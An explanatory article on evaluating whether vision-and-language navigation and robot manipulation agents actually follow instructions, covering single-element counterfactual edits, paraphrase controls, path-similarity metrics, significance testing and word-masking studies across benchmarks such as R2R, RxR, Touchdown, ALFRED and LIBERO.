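# Testing whether navigation and manipulation agents follow instructions by changing one element of the instruction

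## Why reaching the goal does not show that an agent followed the instruction

An embodied agent is a program that sees a building, a street or a table top through a camera and acts there, as a real robot or inside a simulator. Many such agents also take an instruction in ordinary language, such as a description of a route or a request to put a bowl on a plate. Researchers mostly grade them by outcome, such as whether the agent ended up in the right place. But an agent can reach the goal without using the instruction if the scene leaves only one sensible thing to do, or if training has taught it one habit. A more direct test is to change one element of the instruction (a landmark, a turn, the order of two steps, the object to fetch), leave everything else the same, and check whether the agent follows the new instruction.

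### Following a written route

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent must follow a written description of a route through a place that it sees only in images. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) named the task and introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset of 21,567 instructions for 7,189 routes through real buildings. One instruction begins "Go up the stairs and turn right", then directs the agent past the bathroom to a stop beside the bed. It is shorter than the average of 29 words, but it includes landmarks, a turn, an order of steps and a place to stop, each of which an experimenter could change.

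R2R represents each building as 360-degree panoramas taken from viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart, and a graph records which viewpoints a robot could pass between. At each step, the agent picks a neighbouring viewpoint and the simulator puts it there directly. A route takes four to six moves.

Two other datasets use the same kind of graph. *Room-Across-Room* (RxR; Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same buildings as R2R, with longer instructions (78 words on average, in English, Hindi and Telugu) and longer, less direct routes. The routes are less direct because R2R's are all shortest paths of similar length, and Ku and colleagues worried that agents that "mostly ignore the language" might still do well on them. *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) is set outdoors. It links 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of New York City into one large graph, on which an agent moves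 forward, turns left or right to face the next street edge, or stops. A typical instruction has the agent set off with the flow of traffic and turn left at the first traffic light. Touchdown's routes average 34 viewpoints, against 6 for R2R (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*).

An agent on the navigation graph always knows where it can go next, never gets stuck on a table leg, and is given its exact position. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) calls the remaining task "visually-guided graph search" and moves the R2R routes into continuous 3D reconstructions of the same buildings to create R2R-CE, for "continuous environments". Of the R2R routes, 77% turned out to be passable in the reconstructions. With each action, the agent moves forward 0.25 metres, turns 15 degrees left or right, or stops, and an average route takes about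 55 actions. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition version of RxR-CE, the continuous counterpart of RxR, which uses the same forward step but turns of 30 degrees.

Moving from a graph to continuous space removes hints that the graph supplied, but it also makes an agent's response to a changed word harder to identify. On a graph, the agent responds to a word such as "left" by choosing among a few viewpoints, which is easy to observe. In continuous space, the same turn is spread over several small rotations and steps, and an agent may interpret the new wording correctly but then get stuck on a chair.

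### Moving step by step or ranking whole paths

Most VLN agents are sequential, meaning that they choose each move based on the instruction and what they have seen so far. The first R2R agent was sequential and used two recurrent networks. One read the instruction word by word. At each step, the other took in the current image and the previous action, weighted the words by their relevance at that moment, and produced a probability for each of six actions: left, right, up, down, forward and stop.

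A path-ranking agent receives a list of complete candidate paths, scores each one against the instruction, and picks the best. The scores can come from a "speaker" model, which Krantz and colleagues mention among the common techniques. A speaker runs the task in reverse, writing an instruction for a given path. The agent then picks the path for which the speaker would most probably have written the actual instruction. VLN-BERT ranks paths, while the similarly named Recurrent VLN-BERT moves step by step.

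The two designs can respond differently to the same edit. In a step-by-step agent, a changed turn matters at the point on the route where it applies, and a mistake there takes the agent away from the landmarks in the rest of the instruction. In a path-ranking agent, the changed word shifts the score of every candidate path, but the agent's choice changes only if a different path now scores highest. If the list lacks the path that the new wording describes, the agent cannot choose it, even if it interpreted the instruction correctly.

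### Household tasks and robot arms

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues, 2019) added object handling. Its agent works in simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and gets a goal sentence such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker" along with step-by-step instructions. It has thirteen actions, including picking up, opening, slicing and switching on. To handle an object, it must mark that object's pixels in the image. The demonstrations average 50 steps. Ranking whole candidate paths is hardly practical in this setting. Shridhar and colleagues consider searching over alternative action sequences infeasible because the sequences are long, there are many possibilities, and some actions, such as slicing an apple, can't be undone.

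ALFRED instructions are also partly redundant, since the goal sentence already implies much of what the steps describe. An agent might complete a task using only the goal sentence or only the steps, and an experimenter who edits just one of them makes the two contradict each other.

The newest agents in this field are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Researchers make them by taking a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and training it further to output actions. These actions are small forward moves and turns for a navigation VLA, and movements of a robot arm and its gripper, usually over a table top, for a manipulation VLA.

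LIBERO is a common simulator benchmark for robot arms, with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, so they sorted part of it into suites of ten tasks, with each suite varying one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only their locations distinguish them. LIBERO-Object has a different object to pick and place in every task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them.

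### What success measures, and what it misses

The standard measure for all these agents is the success rate, the share of episodes that end at the goal. For R2R, Anderson and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal. This allows an error of about one viewpoint. Every route starts at least 5 metres from the goal, so no agent can succeed by standing still. Touchdown's equivalent measure, task completion, requires the agent to stop at the goal viewpoint or one of its neighbours.

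ALFRED and LIBERO check the state of the world. In ALFRED, the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions: a potato is in slices, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. Task success requires all four. A partial score gives credit for each, so an agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter gets two out of four. LIBERO's simulator ends the episode as soon as every goal condition holds, such as the bowl being on the plate.

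None of these figures accounts for the route or the order of steps. Anderson and colleagues reasonably chose not to score the trajectory in R2R, because many instructions do not specify a path. People who followed R2R instructions in the simulator reached the goal in 86.4% of cases, so the instructions are good enough to guide a person to the goal. That result does not show whether an agent needs the instructions to reach it.

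Take a corridor with one exit, and an instruction to walk down the corridor and leave by the door at the end. An agent that has learned to keep moving until it leaves a room will succeed every time. So will an agent that reads the sentence. Now suppose a set of ten episodes: six of them with a single exit, and four in which the corridor forks into two equally inviting branches. The agent that never reads gets all six of the easy ones and, guessing, two of the four forks on average. That makes 80%. A second agent reads every word correctly but twice stops too early, and it scores 80% as well. (The numbers are invented; the ambiguity is real.)

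An agent can also match the reference path without following the instruction. RxR's continuous competition ranks entries by how closely the agent's path matches the reference path, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a better measure than the end point alone for a dataset full of detours, but in the corridor with one exit, an agent that ignores the instruction can still match the reference path perfectly. *NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for navigation VLAs in general, a good match with the reference path is only indirect evidence of instruction following, since the images or the history of earlier moves may have been enough to produce it.

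The same thing happens with a robot arm through training. For example, fifty demonstrations on a table with a bowl, a plate and a bottle might all show the arm putting the bowl on the plate. The model is trained to reproduce these movements, and it can predict them from the image of the table alone. The instruction adds no information, so training does not push the model to use it. If someone then asks for the bottle, the arm may well reach for the bowl.

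The bare table is a shortcut, that is, a cue other than the instruction's meaning that is enough to succeed on the usual test. LIBERO-Goal removes this shortcut because its ten tasks share a single layout, so the opening image doesn't show which task the robot has been given. Even there, a model could succeed by treating the ten fixed sentences as labels for ten movements, without having learned what "bowl" refers to. How common shortcuts are varies among the standard datasets and has to be measured.

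### Changing one element

To address this, the experimenter keeps the scene and starting position fixed and makes a single-element edit, which changes one part of the instruction and leaves the rest as it was. The experimenter then compares the agent's behaviour with what the new wording requires. In the R2R example, the agent starts at the foot of the same stairs, but the edit replaces "right" with "left", so the agent should go left at the top.

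A counterfactual instruction is an edited instruction that calls for different behaviour in the same scene from the same start. The scene must offer a real alternative, so only four of the ten invented episodes can be used, those with forks. The six single-exit corridors have no other route to ask for. When the edited instruction names the other branch at a fork, the reader changes course while the guesser keeps guessing, which distinguishes the two agents.

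It is easy to confuse whether an agent's behaviour changes at all, whether it changes correctly, and whether it stays the same when only the wording changes. Four imaginary agents at the top of the stairs show why we need to ask all three questions. The last test in the table is a paraphrase control, which rewords the instruction but keeps its meaning.

| Agent | "turn right" | "turn left" | "take the way on your right" | Likely reading |
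|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | goes right | goes right | goes right | the turn word has no effect |
| B | goes right | stops on the landing | goes right | the word has an effect, but the wrong one |
| C | goes right | goes left | goes left | any unfamiliar wording sends it left |
| D | goes right | goes left | goes right | it follows the turn word |

Testing only whether behaviour changes would not distinguish B, C and D. B fails a test of whether the behaviour changes correctly. C passes that test too, and only the paraphrase distinguishes it from D.

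Checking for the correct change is demanding because someone has to establish what the correct behaviour would be. Sun and colleagues object to earlier work that planted errors in instructions without checking that the altered text described a route the agent could take. If an agent is told to turn left at the top of the stairs and there is no left turn, it has done nothing wrong by hesitating, and the experimenter learns little from the change in its behaviour.

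Agent A's behavior also needs careful interpretation, because instructions are redundant and people exploit that. Anderson and colleagues noticed that human walkers sometimes confuse left and right but can recover when the instruction mentions enough visible landmarks. An agent that reads "turn left", sees the bathroom on the right and goes right may have ignored the turn and relied on the bathroom as a landmark. In that case, it failed to respond to one word but used another, which is a different fault from ignoring the whole instruction.

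R2R contains natural paraphrases because about three people described each route. For the walk to the bed, a second writer told the agent to climb all the way up, turn right immediately, pass the bathroom on its left and enter the bedroom. This instruction describes the same route with different details, so an agent that follows the meaning should finish in the same room.

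## How an edit is made and how the response is scored

Suppose an agent in the lounge of a guest house receives the instruction "Walk to the sofa, then to the table. Turn left at the clock and stop by the lamp." The clock hangs in a corridor that leads off the lounge and has bedrooms on both sides. An experimenter can edit the landmark, the turn, the order of steps or the target. The building has to suit the edit, as the last column of the table shows.

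| Element | Edited words | What the agent must now do | What the building must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | "turn left at the mirror" | enter a different bedroom on the left | a mirror by another left-hand door, and a lamp in that room |
| Turn | "turn right at the clock" | enter the bedroom across the corridor | a door opposite, and a lamp behind it |
| Order | "to the table, then to the sofa" | visit the two in reverse, then finish as before | floor space to reach them in either order |
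| Target | "stop by the desk" | enter the same bedroom but stop elsewhere | a desk well away from the lamp |

In a guest house, it is easy to edit the turn without making the rest of the instruction false, because the rooms are alike. In an ordinary home, the door on the right might lead to a bathroom with no lamp, so editing the turn would also make the end of the instruction false. Edits near the end of the instruction are less likely to cause this problem because fewer words after them depend on the route.

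The usual success rate is a poor measure for some of these edits. Reversing the sofa and the table leaves the goal where it was, so an agent that ignores the change still succeeds. Moving the target from the lamp to the desk shifts the goal by only a few metres. If the two are less than 6 metres apart, the agent may be able to stop within R2R's 3-metre limit of both and succeed under either instruction.

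### When an edit is valid

A usable counterfactual instruction differs from the original in one element and still reads like something a person would write. It describes a route the agent can take and has one correct response, for which the experimenter has a reference route. An edit can easily break any of these conditions.

Changing one element can require changing more than one word. If the instruction continues "if you reach the window, you have passed the clock", replacing only the first "clock" with "mirror" leaves two landmarks instead of one, so the experimenter has to change both mentions. Swapping a single word or phrase can also change more than one element. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) introduced direction errors by swapping words for their opposites, such as "into" and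 "out of". Changing "Go into the bedroom" to "Go out of the bedroom" reverses the movement, but it also implies that the agent is already in the bedroom.

The same list pairs "go around" with "go back". A mechanical swap would turn "go around the table" into "go back the table", which is ungrammatical, so an agent that fails on the edited instruction may be reacting to the bad grammar.

If an experimenter changes "left" to "right" in a corridor with doors only on the left, the agent can't follow the new instruction. A place with only one way forward is no use for testing a direction either. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, excluded both cases by testing a direction only where at least one neighbouring viewpoint lay in that direction and at least two others did not. "Left" also depends on which way the agent is facing, so Sun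 and colleagues used only pairs of routes that share a stretch before they divide. The agent then reaches the fork with the same heading on both routes.

It is hard to guarantee that an instruction has only one correct response. If the bedroom has two lamps, or the clock hangs between two doors on the left, an agent can follow the text perfectly and still end up somewhere the experimenter did not intend. Counting either door as correct avoids penalizing an agent that followed the instruction, but makes a lucky guess more likely.

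The reference route can come from a person, from recombining parts of existing instructions, or from a planner. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write navigation instructions and an expert planner with access to the full map to supply a near-optimal route for comparison. Such a planner suits edits to a turn or target, but it needs more guidance when the edit changes the order of landmarks, because the shortest path to the lamp may bypass both the sofa and the table.

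### Edits with no correct route

Some researchers deliberately break the feasibility condition to see how agents cope with mistaken instructions. Taioli and colleagues built R2RIE-CE for this purpose, using R2R-CE episodes from buildings that agents had not seen in training. They swapped directions, replaced objects with others often found in the same room (a sofa for a chair, but not a toilet for a chair), and replaced rooms with ones that are often next door, such as a bathroom for a bedroom. A person describing a house from memory might make these mistakes.

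They tested BEVBert, an agent that builds a map as it moves. Its success rate fell by 18.64 points with a direction error, 8.47 with an object error and 6.66 with a room error. With all three errors in one instruction it fell by 30.64. (The paper calls these relative decreases, but its formula simply subtracts one success rate from the other.)

Success is still measured by whether the agent reaches the original goal. An agent can miss that goal because it follows a wrong "left" or because the word merely confuses it. The fall of 18.64 points is therefore good evidence that direction words affect BEVBert, but it does not establish that BEVBert follows them. The smaller fall for rooms is even harder to interpret, because BEVBert may have made little use of the room's name, or the other words may have been enough to find the way. Nobody checked whether the new text fitted the building, so some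 edits may have accidentally described a real alternative route.

Ideally, an agent should notice when its instruction contains a mistake. In one of Taioli and colleagues' examples, the correct instruction is to go right and later turn at a big clock. When "right" is changed to "left", the agent walks to the wrong place and stops there, although it has never passed a big clock. They trained a separate detector to catch such errors by comparing the instruction with the images the agent collected along the way. They measured the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty instruction a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.80 for room errors, 0.74 for object errors and 0.58 for direction errors, which also harmed navigation the most of the single error types. The detector works only after the run is over, but a follow-up,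 *I2EDL* (2024), detects errors during the run so that the agent can ask its user about the suspect words.

The detector also found mistakes in the original data. It flagged 25 of the 1,839 R2R-CE validation episodes, and inspection showed that 8 of those had wrong annotations. In RxR-CE it flagged 118 of 3,669, of which 10 were faulty. These shares are small, but the true numbers may be higher because the inspection covered only flagged episodes. Such mistakes matter for editing experiments because changing "left" to "right" corrects the instruction if the original "left" was wrong.

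*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner test, in which the mistaken instruction has a definite right answer. The test is built from REVERIE, a dataset whose instructions name an object to find and its surroundings without describing the route step by step. A language model replaced the object with a plausible one that was missing from the list of objects in that room. An object detector then searched every panorama of the room, and if it found the replacement, the language model chose another. In a manual check of 5% of the resulting pairs, fewer than 2% were wrong. The two instructions in a pair share a building, a starting point and a target room, but differ in the object. Agents have an extra action, NOT-FOUND, which is correct only for the instruction that names the missing object.

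An agent could get half of these decisions right by always answering NOT-FOUND, so Su and colleagues also count how often it both reaches the room and decides correctly. DUET, an agent trained on reference routes, reached the room in 53.8% of episodes and did both in 33.8%. Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, uses a trained model to find the room and a language model to search it. With GPT-4o, it reached the room in 62.6% of episodes and did both in 41.4%. Once in the room, DUET was right about 63% of the time and ROAM about 66%, while guessing would give about 50%, so neither agent responds very reliably to the changed object.

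Their main score, REV-SPL, also takes the quality of the search into account. An episode scores zero unless the agent reaches the room and decides correctly. If it does both, its credit is the share of the room's objects that it saw, multiplied by an efficiency factor. With $p$ as the length of the agent's search and $\ell$ as the length of a reference search, the factor is

$$\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{p}{\ell}\right).$$

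An agent gets half the credit if it searches half as far or twice as far as the reference. This discourages it from glancing into the room and giving up, but it also makes the score depend on how efficiently the agent moves, as well as on whether it responds to the instruction. ROAM made more correct decisions with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 (41.4% against 37.6%), but it searched more than twice as far and got a lower REV-SPL (5.6% against 6.1%). The percentage of correct decisions is therefore the better measure of whether an agent responds to a changed target.

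### Rewording without changing the route

An edit changes both the wording and the meaning of an instruction, and either change could disrupt the agent's behaviour. Paraphrase controls, which change only the wording, help to separate the two effects. *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) describes each test by its instruction, its scene and the behaviour that a person would expect, and it distinguishes edits to the instruction that keep the expected behaviour from edits that change it.

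They tried both kinds of edit on a wheeled robot in a mock studio apartment. Five participants designed five furniture layouts and described a route with two subgoals for each. The robot scored 50% for reaching the first subgoal and 100% for reaching both, averaged over three runs. An instruction to pass the lamp and the plants and stop at the bookshelf scored 100%, while a rewording of it scored 33%. Overall, rewordings scored below average and edits that changed the final goal scored above it. A researcher who only checked whether behaviour changed would have concluded that the robot was responding to meaning, when much of the change came from phrasing. With three runs per instruction, though, 33% can mean one complete success and two failures, so the bookshelf example alone proves little.

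Anwar and colleagues also used Language-Table, a simulated benchmark in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. There they replaced direction words with their opposites. In one case, they changed an instruction to push a block right into an instruction to push it left, and the arm went on pushing it right. To save effort, they did not reset the table between a test and its edited versions, so the edited runs began from a different layout. That weakens the comparison of average scores. It hardly explains an arm that pushes the wrong way. (They left out pure rewordings in this experiment because the block might already have been in place when the reworded run began.)

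Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, ran paraphrase controls on a larger scale. They had a language model rewrite navigation instructions in friendly, novice, professional and formal styles, and they separately put the important words in capitals. Two of the agents they tested, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, build on large pretrained models. The third, ETPNav, has a smaller language encoder trained on a narrow range of instructions. These are the changes in success rate on RxR:

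| Agent | Capitals | Friendly or novice style | Professional or formal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | +2% | −13% to −18% | −22% to −26% |
| Uni-NaVid | +1% | −24% to −27% | −31% to −36% |
| ETPNav | −1% | −26% to −33% | −37% to −40% |

If the rewrites preserved the routes, style alone accounts for a large drop in success, and an edit that makes an instruction sound odd could cause a similar drop whatever its meaning. But the rewrites may not have preserved the routes. Jiang and colleagues describe no check that they kept every turn and landmark, and a language model writing in a formal register can easily merge two steps or omit one.

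One of their results suggests that style was at least part of the cause. On a real robot, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav each completed a route in 25 steps under the normal instruction. With professional wording, Uni-NaVid took 55 steps and ETPNav failed. When a second language model first rewrote the professional version in the style of the training data, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps and ETPNav arrived after 49. This rewrite could not have recovered a turn that the professional version had left out. But this was a small demonstration in one laboratory, and a paraphrase control for a new experiment still needs a person to walk the reworded route or at least compare the new wording with the original.

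NavTrust's retention score divides the success rate under changed input by the success rate under normal input, then averages this ratio over all the changes. An agent that never uses language would score 1, the full score, on changes to the instruction, so a high score on them means little without a counterfactual test.

### Counting arrivals at the edited goal

The simplest score for an edit is the drop in the agent's success rate at the original goal. An invented example shows what this score leaves out. Two agents, X and Y, each face 100 forks. At every fork, each agent runs once under the original instruction, which leads to goal A, and once under an edited instruction, which leads to goal B.

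| Agent and instruction | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| X, edited | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Y, original | 70 | 2 | 28 |
| Y, edited | 45 | 2 | 53 |

The edit lowers both agents' success at A by 25 points, but only X reaches B more often than before, by 20 points. The runs Y lost at A all end at neither A nor B, so the new wording disrupts Y without redirecting it. X follows the new wording to some extent, though it still goes to A more often than to B.

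Edited-goal success is the share of runs under the edited instruction that carry it out, here 30% for X and 2% for Y. It should always be reported with the rate for the same goal under the original instruction. X already went to B in 10 runs under the original instruction, so the edit accounts for 20 of its 30 percentage points. The choice of test cases can raise this baseline. Yang and colleagues saw a slight tendency towards the left in their "left" tests even before they added the word, because their filter ensured that every test had a path to the left.

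A stricter score counts a fork only if the agent reaches A under the original instruction and B under the edited one. An agent that always takes the same branch scores zero, because it fails one of the two runs at every fork. An agent that always reaches one of the two branches but picks between them at random would still pass a quarter of the forks on average. X's score can't be calculated from the table. It could be anywhere from 0 to 30, depending on how many of the forks where X reached B under the edited instruction are also forks where it reached A under the original. Researchers therefore need to publish the outcomes for each pair as well as the totals.

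### Comparing whole paths

To score an edit to the order of steps, researchers compare the agent's whole path with the reference route for each instruction. The usual measure is normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, adapted from speech processing and other fields that compare sequences. It pairs the points of the two paths from start to finish without ever going backwards. One point may pair with several on the other path if the agent moved faster or slower than the reference. Of all the permitted pairings, DTW takes the one with the smallest total distance. The score is then

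$$\mathrm{nDTW}(R,Q)=\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\cdot d_{th}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reference route, $Q$ is the agent's path, $|R|$ is the number of points in the reference and $d_{th}$ is the distance within which a stop counts as a success, 3 metres in the R2R buildings. A perfect match scores 1. If the agent keeps pace with the reference but stays 3 metres away from it at every point, the score is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

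For an edited instruction, the experimenter scores the agent's path against both the original route and the edited one, because a single high score can mislead. For example, suppose two routes each have six viewpoints, 2.25 metres apart, and share the first four before heading in opposite directions. Their fifth viewpoints are then 4.5 metres apart and their sixth are 9 metres apart. An agent that follows the wrong route perfectly has a DTW of 13.5 metres against the right one, so it scores $\exp(-13.5/18)$, or 0.47, which is nearly half the maximum, for the shared stretch where it had no decision to make.

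Random walks also score above zero on nDTW. Ilharco and colleagues simulated a million of them and got an average of 27.9% on R2R and 18.5% on R4R, a version with longer and more winding routes. A stricter score, SDTW, equals nDTW for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. The same random walks averaged 3.6% on R2R and 4.1% on R4R under SDTW. Both measures remain in use, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines them among its standard metrics.

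An older alternative is coverage weighted by length score (CLS). For each point of the reference, it takes the distance to the nearest point anywhere on the agent's path, then adjusts the average for the path's length. The order of the points doesn't affect the score. Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a route that visits *a*, *b*, *c* and then *a* again. An agent that visits *a*, *c*, *b*, *a* gets the same CLS as one that follows the route exactly. An edit to the order of steps is meant to reveal this mistake, so CLS is unsuitable for scoring it. nDTW also agreed better with nine people who ranked paths by how well they matched a reference. It was closer than CLS to their ranking in 162 cases and further from it in 46.

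Some studies of word edits instead compare only where the two runs end. This requires no reference route, but it cannot show which run was right.

### Separating the edit from chance

An agent may behave differently between runs of the same instruction. Some agents choose their moves partly at random. Of the navigation VLAs that Sun and colleagues tested, Uni-NaVid samples its actions from the probabilities it computes, while StreamVLN always takes the most probable option. On a physical robot, wheel slip and small differences in the starting position add to the variation. The experimenter runs the original instruction at least twice to measure the noise floor, which is how much runs differ when the instruction stays the same.

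Two runs under the same instruction can end differently surprisingly often. Suppose X chooses its outcome independently on every run, with the same chances at every fork: 70% for A, 10% for B and 20% for neither. Two runs under the original instruction then end differently at 46% of forks (1 − [0.7² + 0.1² + 0.2²]). A run under the original instruction and one under the edited instruction end differently at about 60%. An experimenter who reported that "the edit changed the outcome in 60% of cases" would mostly be reporting noise. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities, discussed with the decision-point tests, avoid some of this variation.

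Because every fork has one run under each instruction, the appropriate significance test looks at changes within forks. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the agent reached B. It disregards forks where the answer was the same both times. Let $b$ be the number of forks where the agent reached B only under the edited instruction, and $c$ the number where it did so only under the original. If the edit made no difference, the two should be about equal. The test statistic is

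$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. If X reached B under both instructions at 5 forks, then $b$ is 25, $c$ is 5 and the statistic is 13.3, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000. For Y, $b$ and $c$ are equal and the statistic is 0. Had the experimenter applied the test to arrivals at A, both agents could have shown a highly significant effect, since both lost 25 arrivals there. The choice of outcome matters more here than the choice of test. (When $b+c$ is small, an exact binomial calculation is safer than the formula.)

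McNemar's test assumes that the forks are independent, but in VLN data they seldom are. VLN-NF's test on unseen buildings has 718 pairs from only 10 buildings, or about 72 pairs in each. If one building has an open-plan ground floor where the agent always loses its way, dozens of pairs fail for the same reason. Even if the correlation between results from the same building is only 0.05, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (71 × 0.05), or 4.55, so the 718 pairs carry roughly as much information as 158 independent ones.

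Yang and colleagues drew several tests from each route and many from each building, and they accounted for this grouping in two ways. They calculated confidence intervals by hierarchical bootstrapping, which redraws whole groups of related tests at random, and then tests within those groups, to see how much the result varies. They estimated the effect of an edit with mixed-effects models, which give each building and each route its own baseline. A cruder check is to count how many buildings shift in the same direction. If the edit has no effect, the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 500.

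### Weak agents

Edited-goal success can also be low because the agent often fails to reach either goal. A third invented agent, Z, reaches A in 20 of 100 runs under the original instruction, B in 5 and neither in 75. Under the edited instruction, it reaches A in 5, B in 20 and neither in 75. When Z reaches a goal, it is usually the one in the instruction, and the edit exactly swaps how often it reaches A and B. Yet its edited-goal success is 20%, below X's 30%, because it often gets lost or stuck on the way.

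Yang and colleagues raise a related objection to judging edits by whole episodes, because one mistake leads to others and distorts the estimated effect of a word. In VLN-NF, for example, when ROAM (with GPT-3.5) wrongly answered NOT-FOUND about an object that was there, 55.7% of the errors occurred because it had failed to reach the room. An answer that looks like a misunderstanding of the target can therefore result from an earlier navigation failure.

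A common remedy is to score each agent only on the forks where it succeeded under the original instruction. If Z reached A at 20 forks and, with the edited instruction, reached B at 14 of those, its score is now 70%. If X reached B at 20 of its 70 successful forks, its score is 29%. This reverses the ranking of the two agents, which now reflects much better how they respond to the wording.

But this selection introduces its own bias, because some of the original successes were luck. Suppose X has a 70% chance of reaching A on every run. If the experimenter picks the forks where it did so, a repeat of the same instruction will succeed at only about 70% of them, and success will appear to fall by 30 points without any edit. The experimenter can avoid this by using one set of runs to select the forks and a fresh set to measure the effect.

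Selection also favours forks where the agent's habits agree with the original instruction. An agent that tends to go straight ahead will succeed mostly where the instruction said to go straight ahead, and at those forks following the edit always means breaking that habit. The result therefore describes how the agent behaves when language and habit conflict, which makes it look less responsive than it is at an average fork. Using each fork in both directions, with the instruction for B sometimes as the original and sometimes as the edit, reduces the problem.

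Finally, each agent ends up with its own set of forks. A strong agent keeps difficult forks that a weak agent has lost, which may lower the strong agent's score. A fair comparison needs results on the forks that both agents passed, even though there are fewer of them, as well as results on the full set.

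## Which kinds of word matter: masking and replacement studies

Masking a word leaves the agent's task unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't have to find an alternative route or write a sensible instruction for it. The experimenter can easily mask one kind of word throughout a dataset and measure how far the success rate falls, though it is difficult to work out what the fall means.

### Nine agents with missing words

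In 2021, Zhu and colleagues masked object words and direction words in the instructions given to nine agents: four on R2R, two on the English part of RxR and three on Touchdown. All nine choose their moves along the way, whereas other researchers have masked words by part of speech for agents that rank paths. Four are Transformers, networks that relate every word or image directly to every other, and the other five use older, recurrent designs.

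The agents had trained on complete instructions and saw masked ones only during the test. To find the object words, Zhu and colleagues used software that labels parts of speech and counted every noun. This definition is broad enough to include "middle" in "the middle of the next room". Their direction words were "left", "right", "back", "front", "forward" and "stop". With its object words masked, one instruction begins "Go left down the ___ toward the ___ ___", where the missing words are "hallway" and "exit sign".

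Masking words makes an instruction harder to follow, whichever words are masked. R2R's instructions contain nearly six object words on average but only about two direction words, so masking all the object words would probably hurt performance more even if every word mattered equally. Zhu and colleagues therefore paired each test with a control in which they masked the same number of randomly chosen words, averaging the results over five repetitions.

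The table shows how much of its original success each agent lost. The "extra" columns subtract the loss in the control.

| Agent | Success with full text | Objects masked | As many random words | Extra | Directions masked | As many random words | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop (R2R) | 49.8% | 36% | 31% | 5 | 23% | 11% | 12 |
| FAST (R2R) | 63.9% | 38% | 26% | 12 | 23% | 12% | 11 |
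| Recurrent VLN-BERT (R2R) | 53.3% | 21% | 8% | 13 | 15% | 4% | 11 |
| PREVALENT (R2R) | 57.1% | 20% | 8% | 12 | 11% | 3% | 8 |
| CLIP-ViL (RxR) | 40.2% | 48% | 35% | 13 | 39% | 14% | 25 |
| VLN-HAMT (RxR) | 52.5% | 32% | 23% | 9 | 28% | 9% | 19 |
| RCONCAT (Touchdown) | 11.8% | 34% | 44% | −10 | 73% | 22% | 51 |
| ARC (Touchdown) | 15.2% | 36% | 55% | −19 | 90% | 23% | 67 |
| VLN-Transformer (Touchdown) | 16.1% | 6% | 15% | −9 | 45% | 8% | 37 |

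Without the control, EnvDrop would seem to rely mostly on object words, because it loses 36% of its success without them and 23% without directions. But it loses 31% when as many random words go missing. That leaves 5 points for objects against 12 for directions. (These are percentages of EnvDrop's own success rate, so 12 points means about six fewer successes per 100 routes.)

After the subtraction, the other three R2R agents still lose slightly more from changing object words than from changing direction words, but the object loss is spread over nearly three times as many words. Per word, all six indoor agents lose more from changing direction words. This comparison is rough, since the losses from separate words need not add up.

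Direction words matter more on RxR than on R2R. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to RxR's less direct routes. That is plausible, but RxR's instructions also contain about seven direction words each, so masking them removes more information than it does on R2R.

### The outdoor results

ARC completes 90% fewer routes without direction words, compared with 23% fewer in the control. Masking object words reduces completed routes by 36%, which is less than the 55% reduction from masking the same number of random words. Zhu and colleagues conclude that outdoor agents depend heavily on directions and understand objects poorly.

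Removing objects does less harm than removing words at random, probably because the random control can remove direction words too. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the control for the object test masks "left" and "stop". A Touchdown instruction has about 15 object words and 6 direction words out of 92, so masking 15 random words removes about one direction word on average. That alone could noticeably lower the performance of an agent as dependent on directions as ARC. The negative numbers in the table therefore show that an object word matters less to these agents than an average word does, but not that the agents ignore objects. The result would have been clearer if the control had masked only words that are neither objects nor directions.

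Counting "stop" as a direction word is a more serious problem. Stopping in the right place is part of completing a Touchdown route, and ARC has a separate component that decides at each step whether to stop. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this component may explain why ARC's performance drops the most. The 90% loss therefore combines failures to turn the right way with failures to recognise the end of the route, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much "left" and "right" contributed.

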